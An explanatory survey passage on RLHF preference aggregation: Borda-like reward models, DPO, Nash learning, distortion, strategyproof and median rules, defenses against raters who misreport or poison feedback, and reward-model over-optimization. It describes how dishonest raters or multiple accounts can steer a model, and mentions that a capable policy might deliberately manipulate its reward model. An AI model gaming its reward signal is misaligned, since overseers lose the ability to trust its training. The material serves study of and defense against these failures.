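B gets 50.2% of the votes against A. Against C, A gets 57.5% and B gets 52.0%. Suppose A and B are equally common in the pool. B has the higher Borda score if C makes up 2% of the pool, but A has the higher score if C makes up 4%, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool would only make the developer more certain of that pool's result. A developer who trains on a public dataset inherits whatever pool its creators used.

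The researchers used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this might happen. They estimated how much each political group valued each option and calculated Borda scores for different pools. Some change in the pool altered the ranking in 306 questions, or 20%, and the top choice in 136. Half of the rankings that could change did so when less than 23% of the pool shifted. The options were survey responses and the comparisons were simulated, so these rates may not hold for chatbot answers.

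The researchers would prefer to train for the average value across types of rater. Earlier proofs showed that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine this average, and the researchers extend those proofs to cover any smooth rule connecting values to choices.

If every type of rater votes on every pair, DPO can recover the average, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. Suppose that half of the students are better off and value the answer without the grants one point more, while the other half value the answer with the grants ten points more. If one student from each group judges the pair, both pick the answer with the grants 27% of the time, and both pick the other 0.003% of the time. They therefore agree on the answer with the grants about 8,100 times as often as on the other, a ratio of e⁹. The exponent is the sum of the two groups' differences, 10 − 1, so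 dividing it by the number of groups gives the average difference, 4.5 points.

This method discards the 73% of pairs on which the two students disagree. The paper proves that, with more than three types of rater, any loss of this kind that recovers the average must discard every disagreement. The method also relies on raters sometimes picking the answer they value less. If the students never did this, the two groups would never agree and the method would have no pairs to train on.

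In a test with Llama-3-8B, the researchers simulated three types of rater: one preferred long texts, one short texts and one medium-length texts. They checked how often each method's scores ranked two answers in the same order as the average value.

| Training data | Separate reward model | DPO's implied scores |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair, from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous votes only | 93.9% | 71.7% |

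Unanimous votes improved both methods by about four points. The difference between the columns is much larger, so in this test removing the reward model reduced accuracy more than ignoring the raters' types did. The researchers got unanimous votes by redrawing the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed. A developer using real raters would have to pay them for each redraw.

A less demanding correction needs only two comparisons from each rater. The developer trains an extra model to predict both choices together, uses it to estimate how much raters differ about a pair, and adjusts the vote share that DPO predicts. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favored answers in the middle of the range, while the corrected version favored answers near the two ends, where the average value was highest. For developers who can tell the types of raters apart, the researchers suggest training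 a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, relabeling the comparisons with those averages, and running DPO on the new labels. This keeps DPO's simple training step but requires training reward models, which DPO was designed to avoid.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, uses a different voting rule. It treats training as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt, in which a policy's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its answer. The developer looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

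maximize over π: the smallest, over rival policies π′, of P( π's answer is preferred to π′'s )

Both players have the same options, so there is always a policy that wins at least 50% of the time on average against any rival. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, that policy always gives that answer. In the example with the clumsy paraphrase, A beats both B and B′ 60–40, so Nash learning picks A, although the fitted reward model ranked B first.

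Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Suppose 100 raters consider three answers to the question about moving an ageing parent into a care home. Forty rank the limits answer first, the balanced answer second and the duty answer last. Another 35 rank them balanced, duty, limits. The remaining 25 rank them duty, limits, balanced, because they dislike answers that avoid taking a side. So 65 raters prefer limits to balanced, 75 prefer balanced to duty, and 60 prefer duty to limits. If a policy always gives the same answer, most raters will prefer one of the other two.

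The solution is to choose among the answers at random. In a three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Balanced beats duty by 50 votes, so limits gets 50%. Duty beats limits by 20, so balanced gets 20%. Limits beats balanced by 30, so duty gets 30%. The table shows how many raters prefer the mixture's answer to a rival's, counting two identical answers as a tie.

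| The rival always gives | Mixture gives limits (50%) | Mixture gives balanced (20%) | Mixture gives duty (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | 50 | 35 | 60 | 50 |
| Balanced | 65 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Duty | 40 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. It gives the smallest share to the balanced answer, which has the highest Borda score (0.55, against 0.525 for limits and 0.425 for duty). A pooled reward model would score the balanced answer about 0.07 points above limits, and at β = 0.02 the exact solution of the training objective would multiply its odds over limits by nearly 30. One argument for Nash learning is that 65 raters prefer the limits answer to the balanced one. Supporters of the Borda count can reply that only 25 raters put the balanced answer last, while the lottery gives the duty answer 30% of the time even though 40 raters put it last.

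The mixture doesn't represent raters proportionally. The three answers get 50%, 20% and 30% of the probability, although 40%, 35% and 25% of raters rank them first. Nash learning produces a mixture only when there is a cycle or an exact tie. Otherwise one answer gets all the probability, even if it wins every vote only 51–49. In practice developers add a KL penalty, which keeps some probability on the other answers the starting policy gave. Nash learning therefore does little for most minorities of raters. It also can't account for how strongly people feel, so if the students in the Pell Grant example always choose the answer they value more, the resulting policy leaves out the grants.

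Near-copies cause less trouble than they do under the Borda count. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change the total share that answer and its copy receive. But as Halpern and colleagues note, a copy that differs even slightly can change the lottery. For example, if two answers tie, an equal mixture of them is one solution. Adding a version of the second answer that beats the first by 50.1% to 49.9% and ties with the original reduces the first answer's share to zero.

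For a short list of answers, a developer can calculate the lottery directly from the votes. But a language model keeps producing new answers that no rater has compared, so the developer usually fits a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. In Nash learning, the policy then trains against answers from its own earlier versions, with the preference model's predictions as the payoffs. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent a cycle, because it doesn't have to give each answer a single score. Nash learning still relies on a learned model, though, which is trained on a limited set of comparisons and can be wrong about answers unlike those the raters saw.

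### How much average value each method can lose

In the original Pell Grant example, a policy that never mentions the grants gives students an average value of 6.0, while the best policy would give them 9.4, a ratio of 1.57 between the best average and the one achieved. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the largest this ratio can be in any population, so a method with a distortion of 1 would always achieve the best average.

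Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and prefers A to B with probability σ( k·(u(A) − u(B)) ), where σ is the logistic function and u is that rater's value. The constant k is the same for everyone. The larger it is, the more consistently raters pick the answer they value more. If a rater picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. The analysis covers one prompt at a time with a fixed list of answers, and the main bounds assume unlimited comparisons.

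Under these assumptions some loss is unavoidable. For example, suppose there are many answers and k = 4.6. About 19% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer and the majority leans only slightly against it, so the votes on every pair split 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but with one comparison per rater, the votes can't show which answer is special. A method can only guess, and will usually get less than half of the best average.

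Making the majority's preference even weaker raises the ratio to 2.34. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a lower distortion, and Nash learning achieves this limit.

| Condition | Reward model or DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, k ≈ 4.6 | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | 2.34 |
| No KL limit, very large k | Between about k and k²/4 | About k/2 |
| With a KL limit | Can grow exponentially with k | Same as without the limit |
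| With a KL limit, when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently | No upper bound | Same as without the limit |

The proof for Nash learning uses the fact that, when k is 4.6, a rater's chance of preferring one answer to another exceeds one half by at most 1.15 times her value for the first minus 0.49 times her value for the second. The Nash policy gets at least half the votes against every allowed rival, including the policy with the best average value. Averaging over raters, 1.15 times the Nash policy's average value must therefore be at least 0.49 times the best average, so the best average is at most 2.34 times the Nash policy's. The proof for the Borda count has to use the same inequality twice, once for the winning answer and once for the best one, which squares the ratio to give 5.5.

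The exponential result comes from an example in which raters compare three answers, A, B and C. They mostly compare A or B with C, which nearly everyone prefers, and seldom compare A with B. A tiny minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does. B therefore gets a higher fitted score than A, even though A's average value is far higher. If the starting policy almost never gives C, the KL limit stops training from making C common, and the policy is left with A and B, which the scores rank in the wrong order.

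This requires a large mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those the starting policy gives. A developer who samples the comparisons from the starting policy avoids the mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward learning can be in that case. Their bounds describe the worst population for each method, so they don't show which method does better on an ordinary one. A method can have low distortion and still serve a particular group badly, because distortion depends only on the average over everyone.

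*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once. A user who is a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker belongs to three groups but can receive only one answer. Solving a separate game for every combination of ten groups could mean 1,024 games, most of them with few raters. The paper's method, GLHF, keeps one mixture of answers for each group. When a rater arrives, it combines the mixtures for her groups, collects one comparison from her, and uses the result to update those mixtures. In the long run, every group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population, and the distortion for a group whose members nearly all share a favorite answer approaches 1.

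GLHF was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison per person simulated from the ratings. In the group that did worst, the distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bound for firm preferences, which suggests that ordinary disagreements are milder than those in the proofs.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a single prompt with four answers and ten groups, each a tenth of the population, the formula requires about 230,000 raters per group to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no fixed mixture of answers beats GLHF's by more than 10 percentage points in any group. GLHF also requires each user's group memberships, both in training and when the model answers, and anonymous comparisons don't include that kind of personal information.

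### Ratings given during training

Live rating involves raters the most during training, because a person judges each new answer and there is no learned reward model to exploit. In COACH, a live-rating algorithm from 2017, one person trained one agent, so there was no disagreement between raters to resolve. With many raters, training averages the effects of their ratings.

Suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. If 60% of people like one answer and 55% like another, their average ratings are 0.20 and 0.10. At β = 0.02, that gap multiplies the odds in favor of the first answer by nearly 150, just as the same gap in a reward model's scores would. The policy still follows the average even though it is trained directly on people's ratings, including those of the 40% who dislike the first answer and the 45% who dislike the second.

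Live ratings are also noisy. Distinguishing a 60% approval rate from a 55% one with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 ratings of each answer. If ChatGPT's users supplied 900,000 ratings a week, they could settle about 300 such pairs. A chatbot seldom gives exactly the same answer twice, so the developer has to learn from ratings of similar answers. The policy can generalize somewhat as it trains, but it uses each rating only briefly, while a reward model fitted to the same ratings can score millions of later answers. In 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs data from ChatGPT to the ones it already used.

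## Guarding against raters who misreport

Reward models, DPO, Nash learning and live ratings all treat raters' answers as what they really think. Contractors on an hourly wage may have little reason to lie, but some raters care how the model turns out. An activist may want it to take his side, and a seller may want it to recommend his product. Such raters can sometimes get more of what they want by giving answers they don't believe.

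### How a false answer pays

In the vote on A, B and the clumsy paraphrase B′, B ranks first although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A. If 21 of those 60 claim to prefer B′ to B, B gets only 79 votes against B′ instead of 100, and its Borda score falls from 0.70 to 0.595. A's score stays at 0.60 because all 60 still rank A first, so A wins. B's supporters can't counter this by misreporting, because they already rank B first and A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive to misreport because fitting a pooled reward model amounts to a Borda count.

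In this case the lie gives the majority the answer it prefers, but lies can also backfire. The balanced answer won the care-home vote with a Borda score of 0.625. In that vote, 35 of the 100 raters ranked duty first, balanced second and limits last. If those 35 pretend to like the balanced answer least, its score drops to 0.45, and the limits answer, their true last choice, rises to 0.575 and wins.

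To lie successfully in an election like this, a rater needs a rough idea of how the others will vote. Contractors rarely have this, but other lies require less knowledge.

### What it costs to rule out lying

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who value an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as its warmth or its level of detail. Each rater judges a fixed set of comparisons. An honest rater chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that her true weights imply, and a dishonest one chooses as if she had other weights. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater i and whatever the other raters report,

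value to i of the policy after an honest report ≥ value to i of the policy after any false report

Both sides average over the randomness in her choices and use her true weights. If she can gain at most a small amount ε by lying, the method is ε-strategyproof.

Existing methods fail this test. Suppose one rater values only detail and another values only warmth. One answer has half a unit of each, and a second has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. A method that maximizes total value picks the first answer, which is worth 1 in total against 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the first answer's apparent total falls to 0.5, so the method picks the second answer and the value she receives rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, because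 the lie makes her look worse off than she is.

They also construct a case in which one rater ruins the policy for everyone else under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each rater's weights and maximizes a cautious estimate of the raters' average value. In a version with small numbers, nine raters put a weight of 1 on accuracy, the tenth puts a weight of 1 on humor, and the method accepts weights of up to 9. Answer X has 10 units of accuracy and nothing else. Answer Y has 0.1 units of humor and 10.1 units of rhyme, which no rater values.

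X is worth 90 in total and Y is worth 0.1. But if the tenth rater reports a weight of 9 on rhyme and none on humor, Y appears to be worth 90.9, so the method picks it. The tenth rater gains 0.1 and the others lose 90. He lies about rhyme rather than humor because Y has so little humor that even a weight of 9 on it would add only 0.9.

This works only because the honest raters care only mildly. If each of them put a weight of 9 on accuracy, X would be worth 810, and no single report within the limit could outweigh that.

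Ruling out such lies completely limits how good a result a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average value. With ten raters, that is 10%.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. If at least three candidates can win and the voting rule involves no chance, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favorite.

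To apply the theorem, the researchers turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each voter becomes a rater who values her favorite at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one rater's preferences or always choose from the same two answers.

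Suppose a method obeys only the first of ten raters. The other nine may see almost no value in her favorite answer and love her second choice. The method then achieves a total value of about 1 when it could have achieved nearly 10. A method that always chooses between the same two answers does even worse if all ten raters want something else.

Picking the dictator by lottery doesn't raise the guarantee. Suppose the ten raters all have different favorites but share a second choice. The winner's favorite is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while the shared second choice would have been worth nearly 1 to everybody.

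### The median rule

The 1/k limit applies to methods that must work for any set of possible answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming more about what the policy can do. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate linear reward model to each rater's comparisons and computes a margin of error for each model. For every feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the mean. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within the margins of error.

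Suppose nine raters report a weight of 1 on citing sources. A tenth doesn't care about citations, so his true weight is 0, but he reports −20 because the answers he wants happen to have none. This moves the mean from 0.9 to −1.1, so a policy that follows the mean switches from citing sources to avoiding them. The median is 1 whether he reports 0 or −20.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes strategyproof methods in a general way that helps explain why the median works. Under any such method, the other raters' reports determine a menu of possible results, and each rater gets her favorite result on it. With the median, the other raters may already have settled whether a feature counts for or against an answer, and then her report can't change that. If they haven't, her report decides it, and reporting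 her true weight gives her the result she wants.

This argument needs the policy to be free to raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Otherwise a rater can exaggerate one feature to make up for losing on another. Suppose the policy can give only the two answers from the earlier example, the balanced one with half a unit each of detail and warmth and the detailed one with three-quarters of a unit of detail. Three raters have these weights:

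| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second rater | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Third rater | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 0.6 |

Under the median weights, the balanced answer wins 0.80 to 0.75. The first rater prefers the detailed answer, which is worth 0.75 to her, while the balanced answer is worth 0.70. If she reports a weight of 2 on detail, the median for detail rises to 2 and the detailed answer wins 1.5 to 1.3. Real answers often involve this trade-off, since adding detail makes an answer longer.

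Even when the features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. With high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. κ is larger when a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that training could produce. If each rater made four times as many comparisons, the bound would halve.

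The bound on lost value is harder to satisfy. One part of it grows with k/√n, so a developer who recruits ten times as many raters needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep that part the same. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much data the method would need in practice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that, with enough raters and comparisons, the policy approaches the best average value. That holds only if the median weight approaches the mean, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, 60% of students put a weight of −1 on mentioning the grants and 40% put a weight of 10. The mean is 3.4 and the median is −1, however many students the developer asks, so a policy that follows the median never mentions the grants. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't take into account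 how strongly people feel, but for the same reason it gives no extra weight to students who really do need the information.

### Charging raters for their influence

A developer could instead keep a rule that responds to strong feelings but penalize raters who exaggerate. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has each rater report a probability for each answer rather than choose one.

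In the example, one rater wants the first of two answers to have a probability of 60%, and all the others want 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone reported for each answer, then rescales these to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets one-third. If the dissenting rater instead reports 13/15, or about 87%, it gets the 60% she wanted.

Park and colleagues propose a charge based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer picks the result that minimizes the raters' total dissatisfaction, and each rater pays for the extra dissatisfaction that her report causes the others. Suppose one rater's true opinion is 60%, two others' is 20%, and each rater's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the result and her true opinion. The best result is then the average of the reports.

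| Dissenting rater reports | Result | Her dissatisfaction | Her charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (her true opinion) | 33% | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

The dissenter would exaggerate if there were no charge, but the charge makes honesty cheaper for her than exaggeration. Even when she is honest, though, she pays 0.036, while the other two raters pay 0.009 each. A developer who wants to hear from minorities would be charging them four times as much for having an unusual opinion.

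The scheme also requires the developer to know how much money a given amount of dissatisfaction is worth to each rater. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company could adjust what it pays its raters. They prove that raters do best by reporting honestly under the scheme, but don't test it on people. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products might also see the charge as cheap advertising.

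### When raters always choose their favorite

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary pooled reward learning is strategyproof in one limiting case, in which each rater always picks the answer she prefers. They assume that raters value answers by a weighted sum of features, and that the trained model faces the same mix of questions as the raters did. Averaged over those questions, the model then affects everyone the same way as a lottery that picks a random rater for each question and gives the answer she chose. A rater can affect the lottery only through the answer she picks, so she does best by picking the one she prefers.

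This doesn't contradict the example in which 21 raters lied about B and B′, because the model there uses the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers in proportion to the predicted vote. If A's supporters lie about B and B′, this model gives the clumsy paraphrase more often when choosing between those two, which the supporters don't want. If two answers start out equally likely, the exact solution of the training objective chooses between them in proportion to the predicted vote only when β is 1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it gives the top-scoring answer far more often than that answer's share of the vote, so raters could gain by changing which answer scores highest.

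The result also fails if honest raters are sometimes inconsistent. Suppose ten raters count equally, and one of them slightly prefers A to B, so she would honestly choose A 73% of the time. If she picks A every time instead, the model gives A 2.7 percentage points more often. She doesn't need to know anything about the other raters, and it would be hard to call her a liar for always choosing the answer she prefers. A check that rewards consistent raters would favor her.

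A lottery among raters can also lose a lot of value when a minority cares much more than the majority. With a lottery, the model would mention Pell Grants 40% of the time, for an average value of about 7.4, compared with 6.0 if it never mentioned them and a best possible value of 9.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. In real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, they found that the lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible value. In the chatbot data, though, some of the 2,387 raters were worse off than if the model had chosen answers at random.

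### Limiting the damage from corrupted feedback

Strategyproofness does not protect against a rater who sincerely wants a bad model. If someone wants a chatbot to give false medical advice, a strategyproof method encourages him to say so and then counts his vote. A developer worried about sabotage needs to limit the damage any report can do, whatever the rater's motive.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate such limits for a model that keeps learning from new feedback. They assume that each new item has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who can see the model's current state and choose the most harmful item within set bounds. The limit applies to the average harm over the long run and holds for every strategy the attacker might use.

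The simplest case is a plain average. Suppose ratings run from −1 to 1, honest ratings average 0.5, and 5% of ratings come from an attacker. The attacker can lower the long-run average the most by always giving −1, which brings it down to 0.425. The calculation is harder for models with more parameters, because the effect of each rating depends on what the model has already learned.

Bose and colleagues tested their method on image classification with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, and every attack they tried did less damage than the ceiling. They also applied it to a linear reward model for HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, using text features from BERT, an older language model. Poor settings for the learning rate and the penalty on large weights left the reward model vulnerable, while better settings lowered the ceiling. The developer has to balance a lower ceiling against accuracy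 on honest data.

The method doesn't yet cover deep networks, so it can't certify the usual kind of reward model. The guarantee also depends on the assumed share of corrupted feedback. If a developer plans for 1% and an attacker opens enough accounts to supply 10%, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Whether a large pool dilutes one bad actor

If 1,000 raters count equally, one of them can change the vote share on a question by at most 0.1 percentage points. Strong optimization can amplify this change when the vote is close. If the raters are split 500–500 and one switches sides, the fitted score gap changes by only 0.004, but at β = 0.02 the exact solution raises the odds of the favored answer by 22%. With 10,000 evenly split raters, the same switch raises the odds by 2%.

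These figures assume that everyone votes on the same pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater, so only comparisons of similar answers could offset that rater's choice. On average, each of Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators supplied more than 5% of the human comparisons. Even a company that collects 900,000 ratings a week may get only ten about a rare disease or a local election, and someone who wants to influence the model on that topic can supply most of them. Researchers have found that a single ordinary user's feedback could alter a small model trained on it.

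If a developer protects a minority by giving a group of 20 raters the same weight as a group of 1,000, each member of the smaller group counts 50 times as much as a member of the larger one. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a few people who gain control of the worst-off group's reward model could steer the policy for everyone.

The median protects against one extreme report but not against many coordinated ones. A person who controls six of ten accounts controls the median. Recruiting more raters helps only if the developer can tell that they are different people, which is easier with paid contractors than with anonymous users.

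### Checks a developer can run

The most direct check is to refit the reward model without each rater in turn and see which answers change rank. For InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, this would take about 40 extra fits. For thousands of raters, a developer would need an approximation. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive one for linear models. It estimates how average value would change if one rater's choices on one question got slightly more weight. The estimate multiplies the gap between the rater's chance of picking an answer and the model's predicted chance by a measure of how much that question affects average value. A rater who votes as the model predicts therefore has almost no effect.

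Removing one rater at a time can fail to expose a group of dishonest raters. If 30 of A's supporters lie about B and B′ instead of 21, A leads by 0.60 to 0.55 and still wins whichever single rater the developer leaves out. Leaving out clusters of raters who vote alike would reveal more, but people who honestly share an opinion also vote alike. A large effect on the model isn't evidence of dishonesty either, because the rater whose removal changes it most may be the only low-income student in the pool.

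A developer can also limit any one rater's influence, either by capping how many of her comparisons enter training or by giving each comparison less weight as she supplies more. This stops a single busy account from dominating the data, but it does little about someone with many accounts. An overall cap also still lets a rater use all of her comparisons on one rare topic. Assigning comparisons at random prevents this with contractors, but not with users, who rate answers to their own questions.

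Repeated questions help to catch careless raters, but they won't catch a careful liar, who can give the same false answer every time. Questions with an obvious answer work better against some lies. The 21 raters who said they preferred the clumsy paraphrase would stand out, because everyone else preferred the original. The care-home question has no obvious answer to check against, so a false vote for family duty looks the same as a sincere one.

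## How hard to optimize against a reward model

Even when every rater is honest, a policy can learn to score well without giving good answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early test with real raters. The researchers trained policies to write summaries, varying how heavily they optimized each one against a reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, labelers' ratings fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

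Reward models from the same project did well on ordinary summaries. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The optimization test used an earlier reward model, which may have been less accurate.

### Why accurate scores can mislead

A reward model's accuracy is an average over typical answers, but optimization selects unusual ones. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is bad. A test on 200 ordinary answers would miss this flaw 82% of the time.

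Now suppose the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. This method selects the bad answer 1% of the time with n = 10 and 63% of the time with n = 1,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can move further from the starting policy because each update builds on the one before.

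*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways a score can fail. One is random error. If an answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the two vary equally, then selecting answers that score two points higher raises their true value by only one point on average. With this kind of error, more optimization never makes the answers worse.

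Answers get worse only if the reward model is systematically wrong about answers unlike those it was fitted to. This happened with the two-page reply about sleep. Gao and colleagues had seen real policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They added that a sufficiently capable policy might manipulate its reward model deliberately. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned against extending their results to models that could.

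### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking over-optimization closely takes more human ratings than most teams can afford, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the "gold", or true, values. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked both that model's score and the gold score.

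The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the researchers found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · ( α − β·d )

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · ( α − β·log d )

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. α reflects how much of the early improvement is real, and β reflects how quickly the score stops tracking real improvement. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.48 when the KL is about 55, drops to 0.99 at a KL of 200, and is almost back to zero at 400. The second formula implies that, for any values of the constants, a policy loses all it has gained once its KL is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

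Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies trained against them could be optimized further before getting worse. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

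These experiments measured how well one model imitates another. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to resemble each other, so the results might not carry over to people. If a small reward model shares some of the gold model's mistakes, the experiment counts those mistakes as correct, and quality as judged by real raters might fall sooner. The gold model also gives each answer a single score, so the experiments can't show what over-optimization does when raters disagree. They also leave out raters' own errors.

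### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine that the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The developer has M comparisons, of which a fraction p are relevant to any given prompt, and lets the policy move up to a KL divergence of K from its starting point. Then, roughly,

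gain in true value ≤ s · √( 2 · min( K, log(pM) ) )

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, which gives the limit of √(2K). The other limit comes from the comparisons, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can only pick the best of the relevant answers among those 2M.

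Suppose a developer has 10,000 effective comparisons (pM = 10,000). The logarithm is 9.2, so the ceiling is about 4.3 standard deviations. With 1,000,000 effective comparisons, the logarithm is 13.8 and the ceiling is about 5.3, or 22% higher. To use the extra comparisons, the developer also has to raise the KL budget from about 9 to about 14. With best-of-n, that means picking the best of 2.7 million answers instead of the best of 27,000.

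The Skywork-Reward-V2 team paid $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. At that price, the extra 990,000 comparisons would cost between $99,000 and $693,000, even if every one were relevant to every prompt. Raising only the KL budget would require no more ratings, but it wouldn't raise the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a factor of about 1.4 of this ceiling when the set of comparisons is well chosen and the budgets are large. The theory doesn't describe the fall beyond the peak because the proof uses an ideal reward model, which gives each answer its expected true value given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against such a model never lowers the average. Real reward models are worse at judging unfamiliar answers, so exceeding the budget can do harm.

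To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide gold scores, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each trained model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score its choices reached at any level of optimization. They checked how well different curves fit the growth of this peak.

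| Reward model, best-of-n | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, error-free labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The figures are R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve explains. For the larger reward models with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fit better than the other curves by a statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, where about a third of the choices differed from the error-free ones, it explained about 95% to 96%.

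The experiment shows convincingly that returns diminish fast, since the curves for M and √M fit badly, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape, and for the smallest reward model they fit about equally well. Each fit used only ten reward models and let the curve start at any height, so the experiment doesn't confirm the figure of 22%. The best of 8,192 answers has a KL of about 8, less than either budget in the example. The team used no human raters and trained no policies, and they name both as future work.

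### Values that came from no rater

Reward models also differ from their raters in ways unrelated to how hard a policy optimizes. A developer usually builds a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that some of the language model's leanings survive in the reward model. They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, with 54 variations on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with those for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

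Reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher and the relationship words lower than those built on Gemma did. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. One developer trained a reward model on each base using the same comparisons. The Gemma-based one gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". The base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before fine-tuning.

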